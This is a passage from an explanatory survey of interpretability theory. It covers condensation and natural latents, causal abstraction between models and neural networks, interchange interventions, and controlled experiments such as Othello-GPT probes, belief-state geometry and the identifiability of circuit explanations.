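Noise also rules out a perfect condensation, though less severely. Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 90 per cent of the time and the other half land tails 90 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it repeatedly. If the coin's type is a latent shared by all the flips, answering a query takes more bits than the joint entropy of the flips it covers. The excess is the uncertainty about the type that remains after seeing those flips, which is 0.47 bits for one flip, 0.14 for three and 0.003 for ten. If every flip is stored separately, the excess is zero for one flip but about 4.3 bits for ten. The better arrangement therefore depends on which queries people tend to make, whereas a perfect condensation would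 be best for every query.

### What two good condensations must share

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same given variables. Eisenstat proved that, for any scope, all of Alice's latents whose scopes equal or contain it jointly determine Bob's corresponding latents, and vice versa.

The proof extends the argument that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Bob's bundle for the scope {Y₁, Y₂} can be computed from Y₁ alone or from Y₂ alone. Alice's latents for Y₁ are independent of her latents for Y₂, given the latents that contribute to both. Anything that can be computed from either variable alone must therefore be a function of these shared latents, which make up Alice's bundle. Larger scopes need one more step for each additional given variable.

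Individual latents don't have to match. In the four-flip example, Bob could replace A with a record of whether A equals S. He can still work out A, because he always retrieves S along with this record, and none of his scores change. But the record on its own gives no information about A.

The theory also leaves information undivided if it all has the same scope, so it gives no reason to prefer either of the two earlier reports, one listing the shared flips S and T and the other listing S and whether T matches it. Adding a question that needed only T would make T a separate concept. The theory can therefore separate concepts only when different questions need different parts of the information.

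Real condensations are imperfect, so information may end up in latents with slightly different scopes. Eisenstat's general theorem allows for this by comparing one person's bundle with a somewhat larger bundle of the other's. It bounds the remaining uncertainty by how poorly the given variables reveal the latents and how far the latents depart from the Bayes net.

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat proposes a more usable set of conditions, called *almost perfect condensation*. They limit the number of latents and require the conditional independences to hold approximately. Any large enough group of the given variables that a latent contributes to must nearly determine that latent, but a single variable no longer has to. In his example, the latents are the biases of many dice, and each observation can be the sum of rolls of two dice. It takes many sums involving the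 same die to reveal its bias, because each sum gives little information about it.

If the scopes within each condensation differ enough from one another, the latents of the two condensations should match one-to-one. If this is true of only one condensation, the other's latents should fall into groups that match the first one's latents. Otherwise, each latent should still be nearly determined by a small set of latents from the other condensation. Eisenstat says theorems like these can be proved, but he describes them informally and wants better examples of where they apply.

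### The relation to natural latents

Any natural latent provides a perfect condensation. Let Λ be a natural latent over several given variables. The condensation has Λ as a latent that contributes to all of them, and each given variable Yᵢ as a latent that contributes only to itself. The conditioned score of a query Q is then

H(Λ) + Σ H(Yᵢ|Λ) = H(Λ) + H(Q|Λ) = H(Q),

where the sum covers the given variables in Q. The first equality uses mediation and the second uses redundancy. If each condition fails by at most ε bits, the score exceeds the bound by at most 2ε.

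In the other direction, for any group of given variables in a perfect condensation, the collection of all latents that contribute to at least two members mediates between the members. It can also be recovered from the group after leaving out any one member. It isn't always a natural latent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, because their redundancy condition requires that it can be recovered from each member alone. The collection meets that condition if the group has two members, or if everything shared within the group is in latents that contribute to all its members. Both results have approximate versions.

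The difference matters in the example of three people who each hold two random bits, with each pair sharing one bit. Their bits have no useful natural latent, but they do have a perfect condensation into three one-bit latents, each contributing to what two people hold. Answering a query about one person requires reading 2 bits, and a query about two or three people requires 3, which in each case equals the entropy of what those people hold. Any two people can together recover all three bits.

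### Who chooses the questions

The construction depends on the choice of given variables. Demski acknowledges that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. He therefore prefers to read the given variables as questions someone cares about, which may use concepts that person already has. By his account, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective and wants to explain agreement between agents without assuming one correct description of the world. But the existing mathematics doesn't reflect this difference, because it gives conditions under which a correct set of latents exists once the given variables are fixed. Choosing a list of questions is safer than choosing the single target that earlier theories required, but two minds that start with different questions aren't guaranteed to agree.

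The retrieval rule is also artificial. If guests asked only one question at a time, retrieving separate answers would be as efficient as using the divided store, and nobody would have a reason to identify S. Demski is tempted to drop the assumption that several questions arrive together, because a guest could ask for two capitals in one complex question. He suggests counting storage as well as retrieval. In the four-flip example, separate answers take 5 bits of storage and the divided store takes 4, so there would again be a reason to identify S.

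Demski also objects that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, so a clerk who fetches one page and then calculates for a century gets a perfect score. A commenter on his review asked why the theory should give hope for interpretability when different kinds of AI may not share data structures. Demski replied that it provides some evidence that different minds would use similar data structures for the same problem, because it proves that they do under certain conditions. The commenter remained pessimistic, arguing that mathematical theories for alignment tend to rely on questionable assumptions and ignore crucial matters such as the amount of computation required. The proof does not show that its conditions hold for minds with limited computing power.

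Eisenstat points out that even the approximate conditions exclude some ordinary cases. In a picture of a tree, one latent might hold the tree's position and overall shape, and another the details of a branch. A viewer may need to see the area around the branch to judge the overall shape, but the matching theorem requires the two latents to be recoverable from clearly different sets of points. The latents can meet this requirement if the tree is much larger than the branch, but not if the tree and branch are similar in size.

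A random walk, which moves up or down at random each step, raises a similar problem. Alice can summarise it by recording its position halfway along, then halfway through each half, and so on. Bob can do the same but divide the walk at different points. Their latents do not correspond one-to-one, but a few of Bob's nearly determine each of Alice's. Eisenstat asks whether this weaker relation is the best possible, and whether it extends to the schemes physicists use to coarse-grain models of magnetism.

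### First scores for language models

Eisenstat's paper explains how to recognise a good condensation but not how to find one. In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) reports computing scores for small language models, and knew of no earlier attempt.

One experiment shows why scope matters. Each example has three words, all about animals or all about tools, and each word is one of two possibilities for that topic. A small trained network represents the topic perfectly. An engineer might look for the topic's scope by deleting it from the network and checking which predictions get worse. Deleting the topic doesn't worsen the prediction of the first word, because the network makes that prediction before it receives any evidence about the topic. The engineer would therefore assign the topic only to the second and third words, and a query about the first two words would take 4 bits instead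 of 3. Measuring which words the topic shares information with gives the correct scope.

For larger tests, Kirchner took activations from 50,000 short passages and extracted features using a sparse autoencoder, principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variation), and random directions as a control. Kirchner converted each feature into a yes-or-no latent and used mutual information to choose its scope.

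In artificial data with seven planted concepts, each present 15 per cent of the time, the sparse autoencoder got 86 per cent of the way to the true concepts' score. On the openings of children's stories, it beat PCA, which beat the random directions, in both a four-layer network and the language model GPT-2 small.

PCA scored best when the concept was which of 50 words had come first in a list. The sparse autoencoder used separate features for individual words, while PCA used features that were each active for about a fifth of the words. A yes-or-no feature that is active 2 per cent of the time carries at most 0.14 bits, compared with 0.72 bits for one that is active 20 per cent of the time. The score therefore depends on whether the form of the features suits the concept, and it doesn't show that the network uses either set.

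On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing the words separately. Kirchner used word positions as the given variables and suspects that phrases or clauses would work better. The method also involved about a dozen choices, and the number of possible scopes doubles with each extra word. More importantly, Kirchner did not test the theory's main claim, that two good condensations agree. A direct test would be to train two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and compare their concepts and scopes.

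### What entropy leaves open

Even a perfect condensation doesn't determine the format of its concepts, because entropy doesn't change when the values of a variable are relabelled. For example, a whole number and the list of its prime factors carry the same information. Whole numbers make it easy to see which of two is larger, while lists of prime factors make it easy to see which factors they share. Condensation's measures don't distinguish the two formats, even though finding the factors of a very large number can be impractical. An engineer who knows that a network contains a concept still has to find out which pattern of activations represents it.

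In his 2025 list of unsolved problems, Wentworth asks which representations are natural and why technical diagrams so often take the same form. Circuit diagrams and dependency graphs are both *string diagrams*, in which lines connect boxes. He wants to know whether this format is fully general for high-level descriptions and, if so, whether anyone can prove it. A commenter argues that people can't keep track of many interacting causes, so they draw diagrams only when there are few. Nobody draws one to show why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, although a computer simulation can calculate the freezing point. If this is right, the format reflects human limits at least as much as the structure of the world, and a network with a larger working memory might not use it.

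The theory also lacks an account of the laws that relate concepts. Voltage, current and resistance in a simple circuit obey V = IR, so any two determine the third, provided none is zero. If all three have the same scope, condensation merges them into one latent with the entropy of any two. The joint distribution reflects the law, but the score doesn't identify the equation or favour a simple way of writing it. Wentworth asks what general rules such laws follow, and how to derive them efficiently from the low-level description.

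Shani's comparison of mathematical frameworks finds a related weakness in information theory. It rates information theory as naturally supporting four of the thirteen things people do with concepts, which are abstracting, communicating, discriminating and learning. Information theory needs outside additions for composition (building complex concepts from simpler ones) and inference (drawing new conclusions from existing knowledge). Logic naturally supports both, but needs additions for learning and judging similarity. These ratings are judgments, and Shani tested information theory using the information bottleneck, which has no equivalent of scopes. Condensation does identify which latents are needed to rebuild each given variable, but the rule for combining them can be any function.

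Generating realistic low-level detail from a high-level state is a further problem. It is easy for a dilute gas at equilibrium, because one can place the molecules at random and draw their speeds from the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution. For most systems, Wentworth does not know how to do it efficiently. A natural latent accounts for the influence of distant parts, but each small region also depends on what lies along its boundary. Filling in one patch of a street scene, for example, requires realistic surroundings, and generating those is the same problem again. Condensation stores the remaining detail in latents that contribute to only one given variable. It can therefore reproduce a scene whose latents are known, but generating a new scene requires drawing the latents from the right distribution, which the theory assumes is known.

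## Theory: when one causal model is an abstraction of another

Natural latents and condensation both start from a probability distribution, so they concern what someone can learn by observing a system. A summary can be perfect for that purpose and still mislead someone who wants to intervene on the system.

Total cholesterol is a real example. Blood carries cholesterol in two main forms, LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues recount that researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and put patients on diets to raise or lower it. Some trials found that a higher total increased the risk of heart disease, and others found that it reduced the risk.

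Suppose, with invented numbers, that risk is 2 × LDL − HDL and that everyone in a town has an HDL of 50. If total cholesterol is LDL plus HDL, risk is then 2 × total − 150, so a doctor who knows only the total can predict it without error. A patient with an LDL of 150 has a total of 200 and a risk of 250. She adopts a diet that raises her HDL to 70 and leaves her LDL unchanged. Her total rises to 220, so the doctor's formula gives a risk of 290, but her real risk falls to 230.

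Setting the total to 200 has no single effect, so a better formula would not help. An LDL of 130 with an HDL of 70 gives a risk of 190, while an LDL of 150 with an HDL of 50 gives 250. The high-level intervention is undefined until we specify how to carry it out. If diets could change only LDL, the total would be a good causal variable in this town. Whether a summary works therefore depends on which interventions are possible.

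Research on neural networks runs into the same difficulty. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) points out that a successful probe does not show that the network uses the property. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond, a good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but that is no evidence that the pond represents the word.

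### Two routes to the same answer

A causal abstraction relates a low-level structural causal model, L, to a high-level one, H. The definition from which most later ones descend is the *exact transformation* of Rubenstein and colleagues. It uses two maps. The map τ turns each low-level state into a high-level state, and the map ω turns each allowed low-level intervention into a high-level one. Let P_L(i) be the distribution of low-level outcomes after intervention i, and P_H the same for the high level. Then, for every allowed i,

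τ(P_L(i)) = P_H(ω(i)).

On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and then summarise the outcome. On the right, we summarise the intervention and then carry it out in the small model. When both routes give the same result, mathematicians say they *commute*. Israeli and Goldenfeld's test for cellular automata has the same structure, with the passage of time in place of an intervention.

In an example where abstraction succeeds, two taps feed two tanks. Tank A receives 70 per cent of the water from tap 1 and 20 per cent of the water from tap 2, and tank B receives the rest. The high-level model has two variables, the total flow out of the taps and the total flow into the tanks, and an equation that makes them equal.

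Suppose an engineer sets the taps to 10 and 20 litres a minute. Tank A receives 7 + 4 = 11 litres and tank B receives 3 + 16 = 19, for a total of 30. If we first translate the intervention into the high-level model, it becomes "set the total tap flow to 30", and the equation also gives 30. Setting the taps to 25 and 5 sends 18.5 litres to tank A and 11.5 to tank B, again a total of 30. This high-level intervention has the same effect however the engineer carries it out, unlike "set the total cholesterol to 200". If tap 2 leaked a tenth of its water, the condition would fail, because the two settings would deliver different totals, 28 and 29.5 litres.

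Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general result for averages. Suppose n causes act linearly on m effects, and one unit of any cause adds the same amount, a, to the sum of the effects. Then the average effect is na/m times the average cause, plus noise (the published theorem omits the n). The allowed interventions must set all the causes together, because fixing only one does not fix their average.

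The definition also restricts ω. Every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, because otherwise nobody could carry it out. And if one low-level intervention only adds to another, the same must be true of their high-level versions. Matching probabilities don't guarantee this second condition. Suppose tap 1 always runs at 1 litre a minute and tap 2 runs at a random rate. Shutting tap 2 makes the total 1, and then shutting tap 1 as well makes it 0. The engineer can shut one tap after the other without undoing anything, but "set the total to 1" and "set the total to 0" contradict each other.

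The same definition covers systems that settle down over time. For example, suppose two quantities are updated at every step, each becoming 1 plus half the other's previous value. They settle at 2. If someone holds the first at 4 permanently, the second settles at 3. The high-level model leaves out time and keeps two equations, Y₁ = ½Y₂ + 1 and Y₂ = ½Y₁ + 1. Replacing the first equation with Y₁ = 4 also gives Y₂ = 3. The two variables in this model can cause each other without paradox because the model summarises a process in which causes always come before their effects.

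### Closing the loopholes

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that exact transformations can connect unrelated models, such as a model of a thermostat and a model of an election. If each model has a single known set of background conditions and allows no interventions, mapping every state of the thermostat to the election result is an exact transformation. A similar map works in reverse, so each model counts as an abstraction of the other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a subtler case, in which rearranging equally probable values preserves the match between models even though the rearrangement has no causal meaning.

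Beckers and Halpern therefore define a *uniform transformation*, which has to work for every probability distribution over the low-level background conditions. This stops anyone from satisfying the definition by picking a convenient distribution.

This definition still lets people choose a convenient ω. In one model, a second switch copies the first, and the only allowed intervention sets the first switch. In another, the switches are unconnected, and the only allowed intervention sets both to the same value. If ω pairs these interventions, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although they disagree about whether the first switch affects the second. Deriving ω from τ fixes this. A low-level intervention then corresponds to a high-level one only if τ maps the low-level states still possible under the first onto exactly the high-level states still possible under the second.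 Fixing the taps at 10 and 20 corresponds to fixing the total at 30. Fixing only tap 1 at 10 corresponds to no setting of the total, because any total of 10 or more is still possible.

A high-level model could also contain something with no counterpart in the low-level one, such as an extra switch that would change every equation if turned off. Beckers and Halpern exclude this by requiring every high-level state to be the image under τ of some low-level state. They call the repaired relation a *τ-abstraction*.

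Their *strong abstraction* also requires every intervention on the high-level variables to have a low-level counterpart, and it considers every low-level intervention that corresponds to a high-level one, instead of a chosen few. Some sensible summaries fail this, such as describing a moving object by its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh, instead of its mass m, speed v and height h. With a mass of 1 kilogram, a speed of 1 metre per second and a height of 1 metre, the energies are 0.5 and 9.81 joules, and doubling the mass doubles both. But fixing the mass alone still leaves every combination of energies possible. By the rule for ω, this intervention therefore corresponds to doing nothing at the high level, so the high-level model predicts no change. The summary is still a τ-abstraction if the allowed interventions set mass, speed and height together.

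The strictest version is *constructive abstraction*. It divides the low-level variables into separate groups, computes each high-level variable from its own group, and ignores any variables left over. Beckers and Halpern expect it to be the most useful version in practice and conjecture that strong abstractions are always constructive, apart from some technical exceptions. Their voting example has 99 voters in three groups of 33 and two advertisements, each of which is equally likely to persuade any member of a given group. The high-level model keeps only the advertisements, the three group totals and the winner. A campaign manager can use it to choose advertisements, but it does not represent a change to one person's vote.

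These definitions are all-or-nothing. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern later proposed an approximate version, which measures the largest mismatch between the two routes over all the allowed interventions. Suppose each tap can run at up to 30 litres a minute and tap 2 leaks a tenth of its water. A high-level model that ignores the leak is wrong by at most 3 litres, and by 1.5 on average if every rate is equally likely. The maximum is suitable when one large error would be a disaster. The average is suitable for routine use, but it can be small even when the model is badly wrong for a rare intervention.

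The review *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) describes how other researchers have rebuilt the subject in category theory, the mathematics of maps and how they combine. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) continues this work. It treats strong abstraction as the case in which the high-level model allows every intervention that sets variables to chosen values. In its constructive abstractions, performing two low-level interventions in succession corresponds to performing their high-level counterparts in succession. Nearly all its definitions apply to any kind of causal model with no fundamentally hidden variables, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

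### Neural networks as causal models

A neural network suits this theory unusually well because its neurons are the variables, its weights supply the equations, and researchers can set any activation to any value. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023, since extended) builds a theory of interpretability on this basis. To explain a network, a researcher proposes an algorithm as the high-level model. The explanation is faithful if intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

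An *alignment map* (unrelated to AI alignment) links the network to the algorithm. It assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable of the algorithm, specifies which activations of the group stand for which value, and lists the neurons to ignore. Applying the map means removing the ignored neurons, merging the others into groups, and then merging activations that stand for the same value.

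A researcher tests the map with an *interchange intervention*. She runs the network on a *base* input but replaces one group of activations with those from a run on a *source* input. She then makes the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and compares the two outputs.

Geiger and colleagues discuss a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Three neurons hold x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂, with any negative value replaced by 0. The output is half their sum. For 7 and 4, the neurons hold 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7.

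An algorithm that uses the first two neurons to record which number is larger, and then returns that number, matches the network on every input but not when those neurons are swapped. With 7 and 4 as the base and 2 and 7 as the source, the first two neurons hold 0 and 5 on the source. After the swap, the algorithm has the base numbers but the source's result that the second is larger, so it returns 4, while the network returns (0 + 5 + 11)/2 = 8. The comparison algorithm, which Geiger and colleagues describe as an abstraction of this network, is therefore one only for interventions on the inputs.

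An algorithm that does pass computes the sum of the numbers and the gap between them, then returns half their total. The swap changes the gap to 5, so this algorithm also gives (11 + 5)/2 = 8. Both algorithms give the right output on every input, so telling them apart requires intervening on the network's internals.

In a larger example, the input is four shapes, and the answer is "true" if the first two and the last two both match, or if neither pair does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Suppose the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, which gives "false", and the source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle. Replacing the base's result for the first pair with the source's result, "different", makes both pairs different and changes the answer to "true". Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow this algorithm. With three possible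 shapes there are 81 inputs, hence 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources. Their code confirms that the network matches the algorithm on all of them.

A pattern of activations stands for whatever value the algorithm's variable has on the input that produces it, so the researcher does not have to decide beforehand what each pattern means. If two inputs produce the same pattern but give the variable different values, the explanation has already failed. Patterns that no input produces have no assigned meaning, so the test does not cover them.

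Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so Geiger and colleagues define *graded faithfulness*. To compute it, a researcher chooses how to measure the similarity of two outcomes, how often to test each intervention, and how to combine the results into one number. The most common version, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

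Such a score needs a baseline. With random shapes, a pair matches one time in three, so the base and the source have the same result for the first pair five times in nine. In those cases, the swap does not change the algorithm's answer. A network that always answers correctly but does not use the neurons that the researcher swaps would therefore still score about 56 per cent.

### Concepts spread over many neurons

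Constructive abstraction assigns each low-level variable to at most one high-level variable. Polysemantic neurons do not fit this rule because each contributes to several concepts. Geiger and colleagues therefore use an invertible map to translate the activations into new coordinates, then assign groups of these coordinates to the high-level variables.

For example, suppose a network outputs 1 only if two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. One of its inner neurons holds 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂ and the other holds −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, which amounts to rotating the axes by 20 degrees. Let the base be (1, 0) and the source (0, 1). Taking only the second input from the source should give (1, 1) and an output of 1. But if the researcher replaces the second neuron's value with its value from the source, both neurons hold 0.94, the final step gets a sum of about 1.77 instead of the required 2, and the output is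 0. If the researcher rotates the axes back, swaps the second coordinate and rotates them forward again, the output is 1.

Geiger and colleagues count something as a unit only if setting it has two properties that ordinary interventions have. Setting two different units must give the same result in either order, and setting the same unit twice must have the same effect as the later setting alone. The digits of a number qualify, because changing the tens digit of 347 to 9 and the last digit to 2 gives 392 in either order, and a later change to the tens digit overrides the earlier one. Flipping a value between 0 and 1 does not qualify as a setting, because doing it twice restores the original value.

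Many researchers expect rotations to suffice because they hypothesise that networks represent concepts as directions. Geiger and colleagues think it unwise to build that hypothesis into the theory, so they also allow nonlinear maps. These maps need some limit, since a proof in the next section shows that unrestricted maps can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

### One language for several methods

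Geiger and colleagues use the theory to compare methods that grew up separately. The table gives their account of some of the main ones.

| Method | What the researcher does | High-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Replaces some activations with those from another input | A proposed algorithm, or a chain from the input through the patched part to the output |
| Ablation | Removes a part, or replaces its activations with zeros, averages or noise | Input, output, and a switch for whether the part is intact |
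| Circuit analysis | Disables every connection outside a proposed circuit | Input, output, and a switch for whether the other connections are intact |
| Sparse autoencoder | Translates activations into a larger set of features | None until somebody matches features to variables |

Activation patching is usually another name for an interchange intervention, although some researchers use the term more loosely. A sparse autoencoder would be an exact translation if it rebuilt the activations perfectly. In practice it always leaves an error, so its features describe an approximation of the network.

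Comparing the methods also clarifies how much each result supports. If a network still does a task with everything outside a circuit disabled, the circuit is sufficient for the task. But the high-level model in that experiment has only three variables, and none of them represents a step inside the circuit. Similarly, ablation may show that a network needs some part to caption pictures of dogs, but not how the part contributes. Even *causal scrubbing*, which begins with a full proposed algorithm, uses the algorithm only to choose which inputs to swap and never intervenes on it. To support a claim about the steps of a computation, a researcher has to change a step in both the network and the algorithm.

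### When one variable is computed from others

High-level variables often constrain each other arithmetically. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a grid of 100 × 100 black and white pixels, which a viewer summarises by counting the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves overlap in a quarter of the grid, so the two counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. Setting the upper count to 5,000 forces the left count to be at least 2,500, but neither count causes the other. The pair of counts is a τ-abstraction if interventions set both counts at once, but it cannot be a strong τ-abstraction.

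Ordinary causal diagrams handle such cases badly. Suppose a diagram has arrows from LDL and HDL to total cholesterol and to heart disease, and heart disease now depends partly on chance. The usual rules permit an intervention that sets the total to 200 while LDL stays at 150 and HDL at 70, which is impossible. The standard method for reading diagrams also fails to show that LDL and heart disease are independent given the total and HDL. Anyone who knows the total and HDL can work out LDL, so learning whether the patient has heart disease tells them nothing more about LDL. But an arrow joins LDL to heart disease, and the method never treats variables joined by an arrow as independent.

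*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model that can mix variables from different levels, as an alternative to these diagrams. Sam Eisenstat, who developed condensation, co-wrote the paper. The model starts from a list of *factors*, each with its own possible values, and a state of the world assigns one value to each factor. Every variable, however high-level, is a function of that state. If LDL and HDL are factors, total cholesterol is their sum and needs no arrow of its own.

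A probability distribution *factorises* over the space if the factors are independent under it. Garrabrant and colleagues define *structural independence*, which depends only on how variables are built from factors. They prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent in every distribution that factorises. When nothing else is known, two variables are structurally independent if they have no factor in common.

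This distinguishes variables that stay independent when the probabilities change from variables that are independent only by coincidence. Entropy could not rank the two earlier reports on a pair of fair coins. One report lists S and T, and the other lists S and whether T matches S. If S and T are the factors, they stay independent however biased either coin becomes. But S is independent of the match only because T is fair. If T lands 1 nine times out of ten, the coins match 90 per cent of the time when S is 1 and 10 per cent of the time when S is 0. An observer who saw the coins under several different biases would therefore have reason to prefer the first report. If S and the match were the factors, the observer would have reason to prefer the second report instead, so the choice still depends on which factors the world has.

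### Where the candidates come from

Causal abstraction has a similar dependence, because it can only test a high-level model that has already been proposed. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they give no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model, though they cite algorithms that learn a transformation in a particular discrete setting. The commuting condition alone is not enough to choose one, because a network's exact abstractions include the network itself, which simplifies nothing, and a model containing only its inputs and outputs, which does not explain how the network works.

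The statistical theories could suggest reasonable candidates for variables, such as a natural latent or a latent from a condensation, and researchers could use interventions to test whether the network uses them. The test would be necessary because total cholesterol predicted risk perfectly in the invented town but still failed as a cause.

Searching without good candidates is difficult even when the algorithm is known. The hand-built network for comparing shapes has 24 neurons between its inputs and outputs, and each could be assigned to the first pair's result, the second pair's result or neither. That gives 3^24 assignments, or about 280 billion, not counting rotations. For a large language model, researchers usually do not know the algorithm either.

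## Controlled experiments: networks whose correct description is known

Small networks trained on artificial data are easier to study because the experimenter knows in advance what a good description should contain. The experimenter may have written the rules that generate the data, built an algorithm into the network, or kept the network small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. However, knowing the rules behind the data does not show how a trained network handles them, so an explanation that describes the task correctly can still be wrong about the network.

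### Black and white, or mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares and flipping some of the opponent's discs to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves with legal ones. Its training data contained only moves, not board positions. They then trained a probe for each square to predict from the model's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Probes with two layers did this accurately, but linear probes, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, did badly. The model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly, and altering that representation could sometimes change the moves it made.

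In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues instead labelled each square as "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes could read the board, and the researchers could control the model's behaviour with simple vector arithmetic on its activations.

Algebra explains the difference between the linear and two-layer probes. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then m × t, with +1 for black. If the network stores m, it represents a black disc as +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A linear probe for "black" can add m and t but cannot multiply them, whereas a two-layer probe can approximate the product.

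Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the two descriptions, so they carry the same information. "Mine and yours" is probably simpler for the network to compute with because the same rules then apply to both players. This is a good example of Wentworth's complaint that people impose their own ontology on networks. But a researcher found the better variables by guessing rather than by deriving them from a theory of abstraction.

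A network can contain a readable representation of the Othello board without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a one-layer model, which plays legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, contains a linear representation of the board. Interventions showed that this model does not use the representation to choose its moves, although a four-layer model does. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further evidence that networks trained on Othello represent the board, from seven model families including Mistral and Qwen2.5.

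### Beliefs about a hidden machine

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment in which a theory did supply the variables. That theory was computational mechanics, which is also the theory behind causal states. The data came from *hidden Markov models*, machines that move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. An observer who knows exactly how such a machine works must still infer which state it is in. Her *belief state* is the probability she assigns to each state.

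One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who has seen no output gives each of the three steps a 1/3 probability of being next. Suppose she sees a 1. The fixed 1 contributes 1/3 to the probability of this, and the random bit contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. She therefore gives a probability of 2/3 to the random bit being next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If she then sees a 0, the random bit contributes 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and the fixed 0 also contributes 1/3, so the next step is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

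After "01", by contrast, she is certain that the random digit comes next. In both cases the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 1 with probability 3/4 following "10" and always 0 following "01". An observer who wants to predict the whole future must therefore distinguish these two beliefs.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. A belief about the current state assigns a probability to each of the three, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal. They used linear regression to map the 64 activations in the transformer's last layer to the three probabilities, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20 per cent of the data also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the mapped points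 collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary data.

The other process provides better evidence than the fractal. In Mess3, forecasts of the next symbol are arranged much like the beliefs, so a network that represented only those forecasts could produce a similar picture. The other process, which emits two random bits and then a bit that records whether they differ, avoids this problem because many of its 36 belief states have identical next-symbol forecasts. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-symbol forecasts.

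These beliefs did not appear in the last layer alone, but they did when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all the layers. The theory allows for this, because the last layer needs only enough information to predict the next symbol.

Transformers can therefore learn a structure that a theory had predicted in detail. However, the regression is a kind of probe, so it does not test whether the network uses the beliefs. The prediction also required knowing the hidden machine, and nobody can write down the one that produces internet text.

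### Searching for an algorithm's variables

Interchange interventions test directly whether a network uses a variable, but there are too many possible assignments of neurons to variables to try them all. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed *distributed alignment search* to make the search practical. A researcher proposes an algorithm and decides how many coordinates to allot to each of its variables. The method performs interchange interventions in rotated coordinates and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch between the network's outputs and the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

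They tested this on the four-shapes task from the previous section, with a list of numbers in place of each shape. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer that was right more than 99 per cent of the time. An algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results fitted the early layers well but the third layer much worse. The network therefore appears to compare the pairs early on and to have mostly combined the results by the third layer. An algorithm that only copies the first item into a variable scored around 50 per cent, so not every algorithm passed the test.

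In 2023, Wu and colleagues extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. Their version learns how many coordinates each variable needs instead of trying different sizes by brute force (Zhang, 2024, *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*). On a simple numerical reasoning task, they found parts of Alpaca that behaved like an algorithm's yes-or-no variables, and the match held when they varied the input and context. This shows that the search works at a realistic scale. But they proposed the candidate algorithms by hand and had no independent record of how Alpaca does the task to check the result against.

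### Counting the explanations that pass

A good score also does not rule out other explanations that would score as well. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data, under stated assumptions, single out one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and enumerated the explanations by computer.

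In one search, they looked for circuits that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and tried to read each neuron as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or more than 45,000 explanations in all. In another search, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched it under every interchange intervention. XOR has many formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", but they tried only two candidate algorithms. Both matched perfectly, and the two together fitted the network in 159 different ways.

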